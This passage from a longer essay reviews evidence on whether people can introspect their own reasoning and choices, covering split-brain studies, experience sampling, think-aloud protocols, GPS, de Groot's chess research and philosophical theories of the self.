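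Each choice matched what the hemisphere controlling that hand had received. The researchers then asked P.S. why he had made these choices. The hemisphere he relied on for speech had information about the claw and could register both hands pointing, but it had no information about the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, rather than saying he had no idea why he had picked the shovel.

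Gazzaniga attributes such answers to the "interpreter", a system in the left hemisphere that explains a person's behaviour using whatever information it has. He thinks everyone has one. The case is good evidence that a brain can produce a confident explanation without access to the real cause and without any sense that something is missing. It doesn't show how often this happens in other people, whose callosum would normally have passed on the information about the snow, and even P.S. explained his choice of the chicken correctly.

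### One mind or two

If P.S.'s right hemisphere understood the snow scene and picked the shovel, it may have had a mind of its own. Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on such patients, thought that the operation left them with two separate streams of consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the facts, because patients act as if they have two minds in the laboratory and one almost everywhere else.

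Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two split-brain patients. The patients could report, with either hand or in words, whether a shape had appeared anywhere in view and where it was. On the traditional view, they should have been able to respond to a shape on the left only with the left hand, and should have been unable to mention it. They could not, however, compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious person.

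Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that other routes could produce the same unified behaviour. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and pathways deeper in the brain can carry rough information such as location. One hemisphere can also cue the other, for instance by moving the eyes, which both can detect. These routes would be good enough to report where something was but too crude for a detailed comparison, which is roughly the pattern Pinto and colleagues found. So the behaviour is compatible with either one mind or two that cooperate well.

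More recently, Santander and colleagues (2025) scanned patients after the operation in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Complete cuts had largely disrupted coordinated activity between the hemispheres, but a small remnant of fibres at the back was enough to preserve it. Researchers therefore need to know exactly what the surgeon left before they treat a patient's unified behaviour as evidence about consciousness. The scans alone cannot settle whether a patient's consciousness is unified, because coordinated activity is not the same as shared experience.

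The dispute matters to the unity claim because split-brain patients generally say they feel like one person. If Sperry was right, patients can feel this way even with two thinkers in one head, perhaps because only one of them speaks. On Pinto's view the feeling is accurate, but it took experiments to show that.

### Choices that people can explain

The strongest evidence that people do know how they choose comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films to watch. A table described every option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute and ignoring the rest. The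 researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to find the weights and shortcuts that best explained them, and compared these with the reports.

People were good at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. In two studies of homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86, and for films it was 0.57. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the correlation for homes, they guessed 0.44 on average. People were less reliable about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, against about 17% by chance.

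Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed new participants all the choices that one earlier person had made, and paid them for working out that person's weights and method. The observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their average correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

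The advantage might come from self-knowledge acquired long before the experiment. Someone who has always hated small homes could report giving size a heavy weight without having observed how they chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they accept that they have not ruled it out. The task also favoured introspection, because the attributes were in plain view and participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

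People tend to explain a choice accurately when it depended on a few considerations that they had in mind and cared about, and when they are asked about those considerations soon afterwards. Newell and Shanks describe 13 stockbrokers whose stated weights correlated only 0.34 with the weights behind their stock selections, but they suspect that asking once, after a long series of judgments, underestimates what people know. In a study that asked for a rating after every prediction, people's reports matched their use of the evidence well. In another study, doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients and, ten months later, tried to pick out their own pattern of weights from 12 bar charts. With three picks each, they found it 48% of the time, against 25% by chance, although a doctor could also recognise a familiar habit without remembering any of the decisions.

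People are also more likely to explain their choices accurately when they follow rules they have learned explicitly. Nisbett and Wilson expected a mechanic to be accurate about how he decides whether a car has ignition or carburettor trouble, because his training had taught him rules he could recite without observing himself.

People are worst at knowing why they chose when the influence seems irrelevant to the merits of the options, such as the order in which they saw them, or when they had little preference to begin with. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, used brain recordings to study the second case. Thirty people chose whether to attend to a face or to a spiral superimposed on it, while a computer inferred the choice from their brain waves. The computer then displayed its answer or, on a quarter of the trials, the opposite. People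 accepted the reversed answer most confidently when the brain signal for their real choice was weak and variable. But the computer was right only about 78% of the time during training, and it was presumably wrong most often when the signal was weak. When it was wrong, the reversed answer matched the person's real choice, so someone who confidently accepted it was not confabulating.

These results rule out the strongest version of the access claim, that people can simply look inward and see why they chose. They also rule out the opposite view, that stated reasons are only guesses. People lack a reliable inner sign of whether they are observing their reasons or guessing at them. In Morris and colleagues' studies, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

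Even an accurate report of this kind provides only part of the evidence needed for the argument about search. The experimenters supplied both homes, so nobody had to think of a candidate. It is useful to know that size counted for more than traffic, but that would not help Benito explain how he thought of a place to put thirteen people.

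## Checking what people can report about a thought as it happens

A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings may still be right about what was going through her mind as she looked at them. The cause of a choice can lie outside experience, so mistakes about causes don't show whether people can report the experience itself. If people misreport even their experience, they are unlikely to be able to observe the process that produces their thoughts.

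The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that most people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm and take their time.

### Clear desks and hidden anger

Most people who look at a desk and consider how much of it they see clearly at once report a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot. But the eye picks out fine shape and colour only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Anyone can check this with a test that Schwitzgebel takes from Daniel Dennett, in which a person stares straight ahead, holds an unseen playing card out to the side at arm's length, and slowly brings it inwards. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before most people can tell a jack from a queen.

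The card measures what people can see, which may differ from what their experience is like, since the brain could fill in detail from memory and expectation. So Schwitzgebel also asks people to attend to parts of a scene they aren't looking directly at. Most who try it decide that clarity falls away within a few degrees and that they were wrong before. He suspects they made the mistake by glancing at the stapler, then the pen, then the grain of the wood, finding each one clear, and concluding that everything was clear at once.

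Schwitzgebel also gives an example about emotion. His wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He looks for the anger and sincerely finds none, but admits that he is usually wrong in such cases, because she reads his face better than he introspects. The anger may have been unconscious, in which case his report about his experience was correct. Schwitzgebel thinks that at least some of it was conscious, but the example can't prove this.

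The case closest to reasoning is the experience of thinking. At a 2002 summer seminar in Santa Cruz, professional philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond the images, inner words and feelings that accompany it. At the end, 17 thought it did and 8 did not.

Schwitzgebel's argument works whichever group was right. Either eight experts looked for a kind of experience they had all day long and missed it, or 17 experts reported one they didn't have. The argument fails if the two groups have different experiences, but he finds that hard to believe of people whose bodies and behaviour are so alike. He accepts that matching differences in ability would make it more plausible. Introspection might also change experience, so that each report is true of the moment of looking. But then the reports would be poor evidence about unobserved thinking,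 which is most thinking.

A more cautious defender of introspection could say that people go wrong only in hard cases. Schwitzgebel grants that it is difficult to be wrong about seeing bright red or being in severe pain. He replies that generalising only from such examples "rigs the game", and that people use what seems to be the same method, with the same confidence, when they describe how clear a desk looks. But his own examples are nearly all hard ones, so the same objection applies to him. It is more useful to ask whether a given report about reasoning is more like the easy cases or the hard ones. "I'm thinking about the ferry" looks easy, while a report about how the thinking is organised looks at least as hard as the question that split the seminar.

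### A beeper and an interview

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt also distrusts casual introspection, but he believes a better method can correct it. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes this method, Descriptive Experience Sampling. A participant carries a beeper through an ordinary day. It sounds at random about six times, and each time the participant notes what they were experiencing in the last instant before the beep. Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes through these moments with them. They repeat this cycle, typically on three to eight more days.

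Because the beeps are random, people can't pick moments that suit their picture of themselves. They have little time to forget a thought before reporting it, and they don't have to talk while they think, as they would in a think-aloud protocol.

The first interview usually establishes very little. In a typical one, the participant first describes her experience as "saying to myself that" something was so, then as "thinking that" it was so, and finally admits she doesn't know what the experience was like. The researchers treat such interviews mainly as practice.

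In a second-day interview excerpted in *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008), a participant they call Evelyn described watching an advertisement for an internet provider and wondering how much cheaper it was than a cable company. She worded this thought slightly differently each time she described it, whereas people who report inner speech soon become sure of the exact words. When the interviewer asked whether the thought had come in words or pictures, Evelyn looked helpless and answered that she was just thinking it. Hurlburt and Akhter call this unsymbolised thinking, an explicit thought about something definite, experienced without words, images or other symbols. Another participant, Charlene, was choosing between two data sets for a statistics lecture, weighing the realism of one against the time it would take to explain, again without words or images.

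On average, inner speech occurs in about 23% of sampled moments and unsymbolised thinking in about 22%. The frequency of inner speech ranges from almost never in some people to almost constantly in others. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, cite a slightly higher 28% for inner speech and put mental images at roughly a quarter of samples or more. They also gave a questionnaire to 260 psychology students, who on average estimated that they experienced inner speech 68% of the time, images 66% and unsymbolised thinking 38%.

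The gap is not a direct measure of error, because the researchers did not sample these students with a beeper and the students were marking a line from "never" to "always". But it fits the interviews, in which some people who are convinced that they talk to themselves much of the time find little or no inner speech when they examine random moments closely. Hurlburt and colleagues think that untrained people assume thoughts must be in words, and so describe wordless thoughts as speech. Wondering "What is in my experience right now?" may lead people to report even more inner speech, because the question is verbal and invites a verbal answer.

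### Whether training cures the problem

In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interview a recent college graduate they call Melanie about what she was experiencing when a beeper went off at random, and they argue over how much of her account to believe. Hurlburt maintains that a skilled interviewer can help someone set their presuppositions aside. Schwitzgebel thinks the right training might help, but he sees no robust scientific evidence yet that it does. *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2011) discusses an objection from the philosopher Christopher Hill, who argues that no method can be free of presuppositions because the concepts people use to describe experience already belong to a theory. He would rather give participants better concepts.

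The training could also teach participants what to find. For example, most do not at first distinguish speaking in their heads from hearing a voice there. Most find the distinction straightforward once an interviewer explains it, usually by comparing talking into a tape recorder with listening to the playback. They may have learned to notice a difference that was there all along, or just a new way to talk. Evelyn's discomfort suggests that she was not just trying to please, but the interviewer had already told her that thoughts can come without words.

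There is also some historical reason for caution. About a century ago Edward Titchener, a strong advocate of introspective training, held that conscious thought always consists of images, while the rival Würzburg group reported thoughts without images. Careful practice did not bring the two sides to agree, though neither had Hurlburt's beeper, which may be an improvement on their methods.

### Minds without a voice or pictures

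Researchers can check some of these reports against behaviour. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse on a test of verbal memory and had more trouble judging whether words rhymed, but the two groups switched between tasks about equally well.

Schwitzgebel said that differences in ability of this kind would count against him, so they weaken his argument from disagreement, at least for inner speech. Some people who disagree about what thinking is like may each be describing their own minds correctly. The comparison relied on people's general impressions of how much inner speech they have, and Hurlburt considers those impressions inflated. They evidently contain some information, but someone's answers could correctly place them among the people with the most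 inner speech and still greatly overestimate how often it happens.

People also differ in their mental images. An estimated 2 to 5 percent have aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, according to Discover's *Scientists Aren't Sure How the Inner Voice Works*. The article also mentions a 2021 questionnaire study that suggests a strong link between aphantasia and lacking an inner voice. Lupyan told Scientific American that such differences often surprise people because they had assumed everyone was like them.

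A writer who finds it obvious that humans plan by talking a problem through may therefore be generalising from one kind of mind. If people with no inner voice can also plan a holiday, then planning does not require an inner voice, even if the voice seems to do the planning for those who have one.

### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) proposes in *How we know our own minds* that people know their own beliefs, decisions and judgements by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. On his account, they have more evidence in their own case, because they can perceive their inner speech and images as well as their behaviour and circumstances. But they still have to interpret that evidence, so they can be mistaken about a thought even while having it. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of his later book, *The Opacity of Mind*, calls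 him the heir of Gilbert Ryle, who held that people find out about themselves in principle as they find out about anyone else.

Suppose the words "Right, the ferry" go through someone's head. On Carruthers's theory, the person perceives only the words. Taking them as a decision is an interpretation, since the same words could belong to a rehearsal of what to tell the children. According to the summary in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014), this interpretation is swift and unconscious, so it would feel just like direct observation. Carruthers applies the theory even to slow, deliberate reasoning, often called System 2. He argues that people can introspect some of the events in such reasoning, but that none of those events is itself a judgement or a decision.

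Unsymbolised thinking is the main difficulty for this theory, and Carruthers devotes a section of his article to the alleged evidence for it. If Charlene had no words or images in mind, the theory has to explain what she was interpreting. A defender can answer that the situation often provides enough clues. Anyone watching Evelyn in front of that advertisement might have guessed that she was thinking about prices.

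This answer works less well for a participant, Dorothy, who was dragging her feet along a hallway when the beeper sounded. She reported two wordless thoughts at once, that her shuffling sounded like an old lady and that she should throw her dirty clothes in the pile. An observer could perhaps have guessed the first, but hardly the second. The defender would have to suppose that Dorothy drew on memories of her plans, or on images too faint for her to report. That is possible, but the theory becomes harder to test as its defenders appeal to more hidden evidence. The objection also depends on Dorothy's report being accurate, and Schwitzgebel doubts that trained introspection is reliable.

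How much of the access claim could be true depends on which of these views is right. On Carruthers's view, people never directly observe themselves deciding or judging. If he is wrong about wordless thoughts, they can observe some of their thoughts, though perhaps not what produced them.

### "I am reasoning towards my goal"

Suppose the beeper goes off while someone is planning the holiday, and they report, "I am reasoning towards my goal." One of Hurlburt's interviewers would ask what they actually experienced. It might have been the words "cheaper by ferry", an image of a timetable, a touch of impatience, or an unworded thought that the dates clash with the school term. These answers describe experience, and a practised participant may well get them roughly right, although they could still mistake a wordless thought for a sentence.

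Calling the thought about school dates "reasoning" also implies that it came out of earlier thoughts and will help produce later ones. That is a relation between moments, so no single moment can contain it. Wordless thoughts are especially uninformative because they typically arrive all at once, with no sequence of steps. Charlene comes closest to having experienced reasoning, because she was aware of weighing one consideration against another. But Hurlburt and Akhter insist that such an experience implies nothing about the underlying process. Her brain might have settled the matter in some other way, with the felt weighing as a by-product.

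The person may have been thinking about the holiday, and can report that. But if they say they were thinking "towards my goal", they are making a causal claim of the kind that the stocking shoppers got wrong. The claim that the goal was steering the thoughts, as it would in a retargetable search, is a theory about the mechanism.

Hurlburt and colleagues find that even when people talk aloud, the "I" driving the speech is almost never an explicit part of the experience, though people understand themselves to be driving it. One participant, Benjamin, noticed a woman in a restaurant and silently asked himself why he was drawing his own attention to her. He then heard the reply "She's pretty" in his own inner voice, but did not experience himself producing it. If his report is right, a person can experience their own thought much as they would hear someone else speak.

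Experiences such as Benjamin's and Dorothy's do not show that several reasoners were at work. Hurlburt and Akhter point out that two processes could run one after the other so quickly that they seem simultaneous.

Schwitzgebel does allow that nobody can be wrong in thinking "I'm thinking". But the thought is true just because someone is thinking it, as "I'm speaking" is true whenever someone says it aloud, and it reveals nothing about what does the thinking. People may also make a mistake like the one about the desk. When they check now and then whether a single self is doing their thinking, they may find one every time, because they experience themselves as doing the checking. They could then conclude that the same self was there between the checks, as they concluded that the whole desk was clear.

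## Using think-aloud reports as evidence of search

Think-aloud protocols, which are recordings of people talking all the way through a problem, are the best verbal evidence that people search. They preserve the order of thoughts, so they can show one thought leading to another, whereas a beeper catches only isolated moments. Suppose a person planning a holiday says, "The ferry, but then we'd need a car over there, so what does hiring one cost?" A listener can pick out a candidate, an obstacle and a subproblem without asking the person to explain how they plan.

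Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon used protocols this way in the late 1950s. They wrote a computer program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), as a model of human problem solving, and compared its steps with what people said while working on logic problems. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of it.

### Means-ends analysis

The main method in GPS was means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference between them, and chooses an operator (a permitted action) that tends to remove that kind of difference. If the conditions for the operator don't hold, the program sets a subgoal of meeting them and applies the same method to that subgoal.

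The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, starts with a small, a medium and a large disc stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to peg C, using peg B as needed. The player may move only one disc at a time, from the top of a pile, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

1. The goal is to have all three discs on C. The most important difference is that the large disc is on A, and the operator that removes it is "move the large disc to C". The other two discs are in the way, so they need to be on B.
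2. Getting them to B becomes a subgoal. The medium disc has to go there first, but the small disc is on top of it.
3. Freeing the medium disc becomes a further subgoal. The small disc can't wait on B, where the medium disc is going, so it moves to C. The medium disc then moves to B.
4. The small disc now blocks C. It moves onto the medium disc on B, and the large disc moves to C.
5. The medium disc is still in the wrong place, with the small disc on top. The small disc moves to A, the medium disc to C, and the small disc to C.

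This takes seven moves, the fewest possible. The solver never had to list all the arrangements of the discs, because each subgoal was to remove an obstacle to a move it had already chosen.

The same method works in logic. Suppose the task is to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two expressions differ in order, and one has an "if" where the other has an "or". One rule swaps the two sides of the "and", another turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and a third swaps P and Q.

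### What was general about the program

The cycle of comparing, choosing and setting subgoals stayed the same from one kind of problem to the next. For each kind, however, a person had to supply a way of describing situations, the operators and their conditions, a table showing which operators reduce which differences, and a ranking of those differences. In the Tower of Hanoi, it helps a lot to deal with the largest disc first. A program that gave the small disc top priority would keep returning it to C, where it blocks the other two.

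Chess programs of the period divided the work similarly. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964) describes the overall scheme as quite general, with all the specific chess knowledge "buried inside the parts".

GPS was therefore retargetable within any subject that someone had prepared for it. Given the discs and the operators, it could also aim for peg B. But it couldn't prepare a new subject for itself. Benito had to do that whenever he got an unfamiliar job, such as housing thirteen people, because nobody gave him a list of operators.

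Means-ends analysis also needs a detailed goal. Newell and Simon point out that a chess player can work out what to do next from the goal of getting the bishop and queen onto two particular squares, but not from the goal of checkmate alone. Many everyday goals, such as having a pleasant holiday, are more like checkmate. As problems get larger, the possible sequences of operators also multiply, so a general method soon needs good specialised advice about which to try.

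These limits count against GPS as a complete model of human thought, but people may still use its method once they have worked out what the problem is. To test that, the researchers could look at which difference a person mentioned, which rule they tried next and what they did when it failed. A match on these steps is much better evidence than a matching answer, but it isn't proof. In their chess study, Newell and Simon accept that a model that reproduces someone's behaviour shows its process is sufficient to produce that behaviour, and that a different process might have produced it too.

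### When talking leaves thinking alone

People may search step by step only because an experimenter has asked them to talk. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) give rules for judging when this is a serious worry. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few items they are currently attending to. The effect of reporting depends on how much extra work it takes.

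If the thought is already in words, saying it aloud should change nothing. If it is in another form, such as an image of the discs, the person has to translate it, which may slow them down but should not change the course of their thinking. If the experimenter asks for reasons, or for anything else the person would not otherwise have attended to, they have to think more, which can change how they solve the problem.

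Ericsson and Simon support the first two predictions by comparing seven people who thought aloud while working on two logic problems with 64 people at another university who worked on the same problems in silence. Both groups explored essentially the same paths, including the dead ends, and found the solution about equally often. Seven is a small sample, but the comparison covers the steps as well as the answers. In an experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished the correct letter in a series of pairs. They solved as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence but took about 50% longer.

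Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle support the third prediction. Gagné and Smith required some people to state a reason for every move while they practised with two to five discs. These people needed fewer moves than the others and later did much better with six discs. In a follow-up study, Wilder and Harvey found a similar benefit when people gave their reasons silently. It seems that having to find a reason changed their thinking, and saying it aloud made little difference.

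One of Ericsson's own experiments fits less well. People solved a sliding-tile puzzle while thinking aloud or in silence. Both groups reached the same subgoals, but those who talked made more moves on the first several problems, perhaps because they planned less. The talking may not have caused this, since they also told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group typed their moves into a computer.

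A much larger body of evidence supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a 2011 meta-analysis in which Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies. Thinking aloud had no reliable effect on performance when people only voiced their current thoughts. People who also had to explain those thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence.

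One study that Double and Birney discuss is an exception to the average. Older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Younger adults did not benefit, and thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

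An unchanged score is also limited evidence, because someone could solve the same number of problems by a different method when talking. This is why the comparison of paths in the logic study is so useful. An unchanged score doesn't show that the person reported everything that mattered, either.

### What never reaches the report

Ericsson and Simon use mental arithmetic to show how detailed a report can be. People asked to add 3 and 4 will answer 7 without being able to describe any steps, but if they multiply 17 by 45, they may report the intermediate result 315 before reaching 765. People can report intermediate results that they hold in short-term memory, but when they retrieve something familiar from long-term memory, they have only the result to report.

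The same is true of recognition. People recognise a friend's face without noticing which features they used, and Ericsson and Simon estimate that direct recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds. Practice can also remove steps from a report by making a skill automatic, so a beginner may have more to say than an expert about the same task. People also tend to fall silent when a problem becomes difficult, so a protocol may have gaps at the points that most interest researchers.

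For this argument, the most important omission is the source of the candidates. Someone planning a holiday who says "the ferry" has reported a candidate. If it came straight from memory, the protocol records that it arrived and nothing about why it arrived before the train. A separate search could have produced it, or a learned association between holidays and ferries. (Problems whose solutions come in a flash of insight raise the same difficulty in a sharper form.)

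### Chess players thinking aloud

Chess protocols contain some of the clearest examples of people searching. Newell and Simon analysed what a college club player said while he spent almost 17 minutes choosing a move. He considered 64 positions, naming all but four of them. He usually followed a single line of play for several moves, returned to the position on the board and started again. He did this 23 times but tried only eight different first moves, because he kept going back to promising ones and examining them more deeply.

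At one point he also used means-ends analysis. He imagined a checkmate with his bishop and queen on particular squares, noticed that an enemy bishop stood in the way, and looked for a move that would remove it. This sequence is hard to explain unless he was searching. He was reporting the position he wanted and the obstacle to it, not giving a general opinion about how he plays chess.

Yet Newell and Simon could say very little about how he selected his first moves. A chess position typically allows about 30 legal moves, so something had excluded most of them before he mentioned any. He may have rejected a few without saying so, but he is unlikely to have consciously examined and rejected all the others.

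The position came from the work of Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master who recorded players thinking aloud between 1938 and 1943. The players included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) compares how five grandmasters and five expert players, who were strong but well below grandmaster level, approached this position.

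| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Greatest depth, counting each side's moves separately | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Total moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Rating of the move chosen | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The grandmasters chose far better moves, although they looked hardly any further ahead. De Groot judged that four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed their chance to win. With so few players and a single position, these averages can't rule out a modest difference in search. The players also varied greatly in how much they said. Paul Keres mentioned 22 moves in six minutes and chose the winning one, while Euwe, who was least bothered by thinking aloud, mentioned 76 in fifteen minutes.

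De Groot suspected that grandmasters saw the position differently from the start. To test this, he showed players unfamiliar positions for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct the board from memory. He tested only one person at each level. Over 14 positions, the grandmaster and the master each scored 93%, the expert 68% and the weaker player 51%. The stronger players remembered groups of pieces as familiar units, much as a reader remembers words instead of separate letters.

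Good moves often came to mind during those few seconds. De Groot writes that they "pop up of their own accord". In one position, shown for five seconds, the grandmaster mentioned a single move, the only one that won. He reported no search that could have produced it.

De Groot attributes this ability to years of chess experience, which teach a player to recognise types of position and the moves that suit them. If he is right, a grandmaster's search may be general while much of what makes it successful is specific to chess. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much recognition and search each contribute to chess skill. But even those who think search contributes more have to explain how players come up with the moves they search.

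### Deciding which reports to admit

A reader judging the argument for general-purpose search can accept some verbal reports and reject others. Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson collected inaccurate answers because they asked about things people had never attended to, so people had to guess.

The wording of the question matters too. If an experimenter asks, "Did you use clearing peg C as a subgoal?", the person could say yes without remembering anything. Their report is better evidence if they name the subgoal when asked whether they had any, and better still if they say "I need to clear C first" unprompted, in the middle of the puzzle. When asked "How do you usually solve these?", even someone with an excellent memory may give a theory instead of recalling what they did.

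Under these rules, a recording of Benito at work could support the claim that he found some of his plans by search. If he said, "Try the hostel. No, it only has eight beds, so where could the other five go?" he would be evaluating a candidate and setting a subproblem. His bookings and phone calls could confirm the order of events. But the recording would not show what made him think of the hostel, and his explanation a week later would be weak evidence of that.

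The recording would also be little evidence for or against the unity claim. Suppose Benito went about shipping books in the same way, trying one option at a time and returning to the start after each failure. A single search process would explain the resemblance, but so would two processes that shared a small short-term memory. Newell and Simon note that the chess player's habit of returning to the board spared him from keeping track of a complicated tree of possibilities, and any process that can store little about its place in a search might do the same.

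Think-aloud protocols also cannot show how much of human problem solving consists of search. They are most informative about slow, unfamiliar problems with steps that people can put into words, and search is easiest to find in those problems. When someone recognises at once what to do, the protocol is short, and a researcher interested in reasoning may well choose a harder problem.

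## Checking whether the self is a controller or a model

A recording of Benito saying "I've thought of the hostel" shows when he mentioned the hostel but not what "I" refers to. If "I" refers to a part of his brain that directs the rest, then the felt reasoner, or inner thinking self, is a controller, and the authorship claim may well be true. But the felt reasoner could instead be part of a self-model, the brain's representation of its own owner, which may simplify or misdescribe what the brain does.

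Introspection is unlikely to settle whether the self is a controller or a model of one, since a controller and a convincing model would presumably feel the same. It would help to know how people without a controller could come to feel that they have one, and what happens to planning in people who lose that feeling.

### Hume looks for himself

In *Of personal identity*, Hume reported that when he looked for his self, he found only particular experiences, such as warmth, affection or pain: "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception." He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions that follow one another very quickly. He was replying to some philosophers of his time who thought that everyone is directly aware of a self at every moment, so that no proof could make it more certain.

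He then had to explain why people feel like one lasting thing. He thought that following a series of closely related perceptions feels almost the same as looking at a single unchanging object, so people confuse the two. Similarly, people call a ship the same ship even after repairs have replaced most of its original timber, partly because its parts still serve a common purpose. A morning of holiday planning could also seem like the work of one thinker because each thought leads easily to the next and they all serve one end.

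However, a controller might be whatever does the looking, in which case Hume would not find it among his perceptions, just as a camera does not appear in its own photographs. He also allowed that other people might find a simple, lasting self where he found none. So his report is only weak evidence that no controller exists. It is better evidence against the philosophers he was answering, who thought nobody could fail to notice such a self.

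### A centre of gravity and a robot called Gilbert

An idea can help people explain and predict an object's behaviour without naming any of the object's parts. *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (Dennett, 1992) gives the example of a centre of gravity, the point where all of an object's weight can be treated as located when working out whether it will tip over. This point has a location but no mass or colour. Sticking chewing gum to a jug's handle shifts the jug's centre of gravity at once, without it passing through the places in between. Even if an engine's centre of gravity happened to follow the same path as one iron atom in the crankshaft, it would be a mistake to call the atom the centre of gravity.

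Dennett thinks a self is an abstraction, like a centre of gravity. People have to make sense of what they and others do, and they do this by telling a story with a main character. Searching the brain for the self would be like searching a chair for the particle that is its centre of gravity.

Dennett argues that such a story doesn't need a real self as its author. He imagines a computer that writes novels, one of which begins "Call me Gilbert". He then gives the computer wheels and a camera, and supposes that Gilbert's adventures start to match its own. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit with one too in the story. If someone shuts it in a closet, the robot calls for help. Yet by stipulation the machine is not conscious, and nothing inside it corresponds to the character Gilbert.

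The example shows that a coherent story about one character can come from machinery that contains no such character, but not that people are like Gilbert. To argue that they are, Dennett relies on research with split-brain patients and on Gazzaniga's view that a normal mind is a bundle of partly independent systems. He concludes that "we are not the captains of our ships". If he is right, the authorship claim is literally false, because the self is an abstraction and can't start anything. It may still be useful to say that someone decided on the ferry, just as it is useful to say that a lamp stays upright because its centre of gravity is low.

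Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, keeps Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity but argues that Dennett realised only part of its potential. He makes the self a centre of psychological rather than narrative gravity, hoping to combine the simplicity of denying that selves exist with the explanatory usefulness of accepting that they do.

### A model that people mistake for themselves

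Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, agrees that there are no selves but thinks the brain contains something that people mistake for one. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he argues that the brain maintains a model of the whole organism, including its bodily sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts. People can't recognise this as a model because they can't attend to the earlier stages of processing that produce it. He calls this property transparency. People look through the model, as if through a clean window, and take what it represents to be themselves.

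Metzinger thinks people's sense of their bodies is generally fully transparent, while their reasoning is not. Someone who thinks "the ferry must be cheaper" can notice that this is only a thought and could be wrong. It is much harder to notice that the person who seems to be having the thought is also something the brain represents. He suggests that this has a practical benefit, because a system that tried to model itself modelling itself would have to model that too, and would soon run out of resources. It can avoid this by taking one version of the model simply as itself.

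Metzinger's theory predicts that the sense of being someone would disappear if a person came to experience the whole self-model as a model. But he sees a problem with reports of such states, because anyone who says "I had no self" is relying on a memory of something that happened to them.

### Why planning looks like the work of an agent

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who attributes human intelligence to one fairly uniform learning algorithm, has a more specific account of how a brain could come to represent an agent that starts its thoughts. *The Active Self* (Byrnes, 2024) describes the concept most people have of whatever causes their deliberate acts. When people decide to raise a hand, it seems to them that their Active Self did it. When they blurt something out, it doesn't seem that way, although their brain caused both acts. Byrnes adopted the name "Active Self" in January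 2026 to replace "homunculus", which had associations that seemed wrong to some people.

The account starts from the idea that the brain is always learning to predict what will happen next. A rock soon stops surprising the person handling it. The specks on an untuned television remain unpredictable, but people stop paying attention to them. A live mouse keeps surprising people and holds their attention. Byrnes argues that people come to treat this surprise as a property of the mouse, much as they treat being funny as a property of a joke. He calls the property "vitalistic force".

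Some surprising behaviour has a predictable result. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't foresee the exact movements of the friend's hand, but expects the coffee to reach the friend's mouth. Byrnes thinks people intuitively understand this combination as wanting.

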